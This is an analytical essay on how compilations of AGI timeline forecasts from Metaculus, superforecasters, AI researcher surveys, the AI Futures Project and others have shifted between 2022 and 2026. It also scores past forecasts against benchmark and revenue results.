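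Comparing forecasts from the same month separates the two effects. The superforecasters' median of 2060 is 29 years later than Metaculus's in December 2024, but only 20 years later than Metaculus's when the tournament closed in 2022. Todd was therefore right to warn that the superforecasters answered before the AI boom, but the age of their forecasts accounts for only roughly a third of the 29-year gap. The XPT's own experts answered the same question in the same months and still came out 14 years earlier than the superforecasters.

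80,000 Hours has updated only part of its page. It revised the Metaculus paragraph but not the table, so the page now gives two 25% dates for the same group, 2029 and 2027. The caption of the chart at the top still describes a forecast that has fallen to five years away. In September 2026 the superforecaster entry was still the one from 2022, although the Forecasting Research Institute had published newer AGI forecasts from experts and superforecasters in June. 80,000 Hours notes in the table that the researchers "would probably give earlier answers in 2025", which is sensible but doesn't tell readers how much earlier.

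Old forecasts can also make forecasters seem further apart than they now are. Ord's essay reproduces curves that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil drew in 2023 to forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Ord adds that Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates of the three, has since moved his later, and that Erdil, who had the latest, has moved his earlier.

Copies of the same compilation can also differ in how recent they are. FutureSearch's tracker appears both on the company's blog and on the forum LessWrong, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026*. Its author planned to update only the blog version. Later readers of the LessWrong version will see a snapshot from April 2026, though the post states that it won't be updated.

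### Is an imperfect list better than one good source?

Compilers have been fairly open about these problems. Epoch AI called its review "descriptive rather than evaluative" and noted when it had replaced an older Samotsvety forecast with a newer one. 80,000 Hours gave a date for every group in its table. The LessWrong version of FutureSearch's tracker includes apologies to forecasters for stretching their definitions, rounding their dates and guessing at the width of their intervals.

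Disclosing these problems doesn't correct the numbers, and people who copy a headline date usually omit the caveats. Some improvements would take little work. When a compiler sets a live source beside an old survey, it could quote the live source's forecast from the month of the survey. It could also mark which forecasters say they relied on others in the list.

Citing one favoured source is worse than compiling several, because a single source also has an age and a selection bias, and readers can't compare it with anything. At the end of 2022, a writer could have quoted 2027 from Kokotajlo, 2040 from Metaculus or 2060 from the superforecasters, and any of them would have sounded like the informed view. Listing all three, with the date each forecast was made and the definition it used, would have shown readers that well-informed forecasts differed by 33 years.

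## How has the reported picture changed since 2023, and how well has it held up?

Between the end of 2022 and 2026, Metaculus's median moved from 2040 to about 2032 and the superforecasters' from 2060 to 2047. Daniel Kokotajlo's was 2027 at the start and end of that period, though it moved to around 2030 in between. The gap between the earliest and latest of the three forecasts shrank from 33 years to 20.

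The compilations of those years each caught part of this change:

| Published | Compilation | Headline conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Epoch AI's review | Median of 2045 from human judgment, 2089 from models |
| March 2024 | Qureshi's review | Most recent medians are 10 to 40 years away |
| March 2025 | Todd's review for 80,000 Hours | Every group has shortened its estimates, and AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion |
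| April 2026 | *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* | Markets and computing-based models point to the 2030s, researchers to 2047 |
| April 2026 | FutureSearch's tracker | Several forecasters moved later in 2025, and everyone who revised in early 2026 moved earlier |

All three written reviews since 2024 give 2047 as AI researchers' forecast because they used the same 2023 survey. AI Impacts hadn't yet published a newer one, so the repeated date doesn't show that researchers held the same view for more than two years. The 2026 review also gives the wrong definition for that date. It describes HLMI as AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical ...", a much lower bar than the survey's definition, which requires AI to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

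### A newer survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The full title ends with "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so the HLMI date has presumably moved earlier than 2047, though the summary doesn't give the new date. The summary also calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which is odd because the 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. The answers were 21 months old when published, so a compiler who adds them to a table now is adding forecasts older than Todd's 2025 review.

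One answer already looks far too late. Todd reports that the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, the month the survey came out. If the solution holds, it came less than two years after the researchers predicted it would take about 30.

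The 2054 date is also hard to reconcile with the answers to the survey's main question, about HLMI. HLMI covers every task, including proving theorems, so it can't arrive before AI can solve such problems. Yet a year earlier, researchers gave 2047 for HLMI, and the conflict is worse if the new HLMI date is earlier still. Some of the conflict may come from comparing a median answer with an average curve, as with the researchers' conflicting answers about their own jobs.

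### The 2026 panel

The newest AGI forecasts from a broad group of experts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters every month. In the panel's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most panelists would agree that AGI exists. AGI here means a system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all desk work.

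The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, assuming it happens before 2100. Both groups gave that an 80% chance.

The superforecasters' date is 13 years earlier than the 2060 that superforecasters gave in the 2022 tournament, but some of the difference comes from the new date's assumption that AGI arrives this century. With an 80% chance of AGI this century, the overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 50/80, or 62.5%. The experts' conditional curve rises from 50% to 75% over 15 years. If the superforecasters' curve has the same slope, their unconditional date is around 2055, only five years earlier than in 2022. But the real shift is probably larger than that, because beating professionals in every desk job is probably harder than passing the 2022 tournament's four-part test.

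In 2022 the superforecasters' median was 14 years later than the experts', but now it is three years earlier, so compilers can no longer treat superforecasters as the sceptical group. The experts' median appears to have moved from 2046 to 2050, but this is little evidence of whether any of them changed their minds, because the people in both groups have changed and many of the 2022 experts specialised in nuclear or biological risks.

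The institute did measure a change of opinion since 2025 on a different question, which asked how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On that scale, credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people changed their answers only slightly, if at all. About 15% of participants raised their answer by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

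These answers don't fit easily with the AGI dates. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, but the median expert's chance of AGI by 2039 is only about 20% (25% multiplied by the 80% condition). So the experts seem to think AI is more likely to matter as much as agriculture by 2040 than to do most desk work. Both views can be consistent, because a weaker system could still transform society, and averages run higher than medians when a few people give high probabilities. A reader who saw only "AGI in 2050" would badly underestimate how much change the panel expects before then.

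A third set of answers shows more directly where the late dates may come from. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. The 80% time horizon, the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours by 2030.

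Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes 1.2 doublings, so the experts expected the horizon to double about every seven months for the rest of 2026. They expected the next 1.2 doublings, from 3.4 to 8 hours, to take three to four years, or about two and a half to three years per doubling. Perhaps they expected progress to slow sharply. They may also have thought in hours instead of doublings, which would have made 8 hours seem much further away than it was. Superforecasters expected 8 hours by 2028, which implies a milder slowdown.

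The year-end forecasts were nearly out of date before the survey closed. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has revised its dates more often than anyone else in these compilations and explained the revisions in more detail. When the scenario came out in April 2025, its authors mostly expected slower progress than it depicts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 by then, and his co-authors' medians extended into the early 2030s.

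The group forecasts several milestones. One is an automated coder, meaning AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A higher one is a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI good enough that the company would rather lay off all its human researchers than do without automated ones.

| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
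|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid 2028 | mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | around the end of 2028 | later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier for two main reasons. Newly tested models had continued the fast growth in METR's time horizon, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

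A rough calculation shows how much each reason matters. With 2,000 working hours in a year, getting from 1.5 hours to three years of work takes about 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old pace and 48 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year removes 1.6 doublings, which saves another 6 months. The faster pace accounts for about three quarters of the total 24-month reduction. Kokotajlo's dates are earlier than this calculation gives, partly because his model includes AI speeding up AI research.

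An AI Futures Project update in August barely changed the dates. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive August forecast had put the chance of that happening by November below 4%.

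All of the group's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo, the most bullish, is presumably near the top of that range, which would move his median for AGI back to 2027.

In April, Lifland had expected the easier milestone in mid 2030. Seven months later he expected the harder one in 2027, a move of at least two and a half years. The group checked the new date with several methods:

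| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of the recent rate of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much each gain in AI capability speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Exponential extension of self-reported labour productivity gains | mid 2028 |

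METR's estimate and the automation trend both describe one company, Anthropic, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. METR's range is also wide, as METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The group's figure of 1.7 is close to 2^0.8 (1.74). The same conversion at the low end gives 1.3^0.8, or about 1.2, the value the group uses for May 2026. If the low end is right, there has been hardly any AI-driven acceleration since May, and most of the reason for the November revision is gone. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusion.

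The revision at least comes with a reason that others can check. The revised forecast is also conditional in an unusual way, because the group wants governments and companies to pause or slow development. If the group succeeds, 2027 could pass without a superhuman AI researcher and the forecast wouldn't have failed.

Other people changed their forecasts after the same report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a risk of AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. It also has a section on the report's many sceptics. A tracker could show several forecasters moving to earlier dates within a fortnight, though much of the movement comes from a single estimate by METR.

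### What people inside AI companies expect

Staff at AI companies expect faster progress than almost anyone else. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared Anthropic's employees with US adults. They found that 91% of the employees expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the employees thought AI could handle at least 80% of their current work by 2030, while only 5% of US workers expected the same for their own jobs.

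Neither question is about AGI, since a system could make one great discovery or do most of an engineer's work and still fail at many other jobs. The second question comes closer, and the answers are far from the forecast of the panel's median expert, whose estimated chance of AGI doesn't reach 20% until 2039.

Experience explains part of the gap between Anthropic's staff and the public. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff and 26% of US adults said AI cuts the time for a task it is well suited to down to a quarter or less. Anthropic's employees see the newest systems early and use them on software, where AI is strongest. They also chose to work there and have a financial interest in the company's success, so we can't tell from the survey how much of the gap comes from better information and how much from optimism.

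Kokotajlo and colleagues give insiders' views some weight. In April they noted that some company researchers they respect were still predicting that AI research would soon be automated. If nobody inside the companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be good evidence against one, so the fact that some do must count slightly in favour.

### Who underestimated AI progress?

In October 2026, Todd compared the forecasts behind his 2025 review and companion article with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were almost the only ones who had been too optimistic, and only slightly.

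| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
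| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

(Annualised revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12.)

Todd made the first two forecasts in August 2025, when he joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. He was more bullish than most of its members, but his FrontierMath forecast was still more than three years too late. He gives two reasons for his early mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often assumed something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also underestimated how quickly steady exponential progress can raise a test score, since a rise from 2% to 4% can be followed by one from 10% to 20% in the same time.

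His other forecasts were better. He expected a time horizon of about 6 hours by the end of 2026, which seemed on track in October, but his revenue forecast of $225 billion for frontier companies may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters also correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far. People who think AI will take a long time to change the economy were right about this, so any argument from his results needs to account for it.

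Todd has an interest in the finding, since critics had accused him of believing company hype in his 2025 article. But most of his comparisons rest on published numbers, and they count against his own forecasts too. His verdict on company leaders is harder to check, because they seldom give probabilities, and any score depends on how late a prediction can come true and still count as correct.

Todd found that the leaders' six-month predictions came true within six to 18 months, or one to three times the predicted wait. If the same factor applied to their January 2025 forecast of AGI in two to five years, AGI would arrive in two to 15 years, between 2027 and 2040. Todd doesn't make this extrapolation, and the factor may not hold over longer periods. Even if it does, the range is too wide to be very informative.

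### The volunteers who got 2025 right

A different group was much better at forecasting benchmark results. In late 2024 and early 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI capabilities, asked its readers and followers to forecast the coming year, and Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. Most respondents who had worked or studied in AI had done so for five years or less, and half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030.

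| Question, for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software fixes | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
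| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. On FrontierMath, these volunteers were more accurate than Todd, who forecast months later and had an extra year for the score to rise. Todd's 2025 review treated interest in AI as both a strength and a source of bias, and for benchmarks, at least, the strength seems to have mattered more.

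Respondents did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. The companies' revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents had simply assumed it would double or triple. Epoch AI notes that the survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but tripling the correct one would still have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", and OpenAI did raise it. Public concern about AI grew much less than they expected.

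### What these scores can't settle

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says the same results "would naively indicate" that HLMI is on track for 2030, because the respondents' median forecast for HLMI was 2030 and their benchmark forecasts were about right.

"Naively" is the right word, because respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the year about as well as those who expected it sooner. Epoch AI found that the later group even did slightly better, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Bayes' rule shows why this matters:

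odds of early AGI after the results = odds before × (chance of the results if AGI is early ÷ chance of the results if AGI is late)

A reader who starts out giving AGI by 2030 a 50% chance should stay at 50% if both groups gave the actual results about the same probability, a ratio of 1. If the early group had given them twice the probability that the other group did, the reader should move to 67%. The 2025 scores are much closer to the first case.

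Todd's results are more informative because they separate groups that forecast differently. Superforecasters did worse than experts, which is a reason to trust the superforecasters' AGI date less. It doesn't show what the right date is, because any AGI forecast also includes a guess about how long it takes to get from high test scores to AGI.

Two hypothetical forecasters might both expect AI to master a benchmark in 2030, but one expects AGI two years after that, in 2032, and the other expects it 17 years after, in 2047. If AI masters the benchmark in 2026 and each forecaster corrects only that date, their AGI forecasts move to 2028 and 2043, still 15 years apart. The benchmark result can't show which of them is right about how long AGI will take once the benchmark is mastered.

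The AI 2027 scenario shows how far test scores and practical effects can diverge. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%, and Todd cites 70–90%. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up its developers' own work, had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted. Revenue was at 80% and, according to a reply beneath the article, has since overtaken the scenario. In September 2026, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, compared with the scenario's figure of $38 billion for the largest company.

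Uplift is probably the most important measure for the scenario, because the scenario's fast progress in 2027 depends on AI speeding up AI research. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought METR's estimate put this acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI's usefulness in research grew enormously within the year, or the two estimates measure different things. A forecaster who accepts the first explanation has good reason to expect AGI much sooner, but the benchmark scores alone are not a good reason to expect that.

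### Did every group shorten its estimates?

Todd's claim was roughly true when he made it in March 2025, at least for the groups with both an earlier and a later forecast. It stopped being true before the end of that year, as Metaculus forecasters, Kokotajlo, Lifland and several others moved to later dates. The passage of time without AGI was only part of the reason they moved.

In 2026 most of the regularly updated sources moved their forecasts earlier again, but not all of them have fully reversed their 2025 shift to later dates. In March 2026 the Metaculus median was still about a year further away than in February 2025. The AI Futures Project has more than reversed its 2025 changes, and its November dates are the earliest it has published since AI 2027 came out. However, METR's report had appeared so recently that slower sources hadn't had time to respond to it.

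AI researchers probably also shortened their estimates, judging by the title of the December 2024 survey, but they answered before the reversal of 2025, so the survey can't show whether their estimates reversed too. The 2026 panel's median of 2050 doesn't show that experts have moved their dates later, because the institute's comparison with 2025 covers only AI's impact, for which the experts' estimates rose slightly. Whether they also expect AGI sooner will be clear only when the institute asks the same people for a date again.
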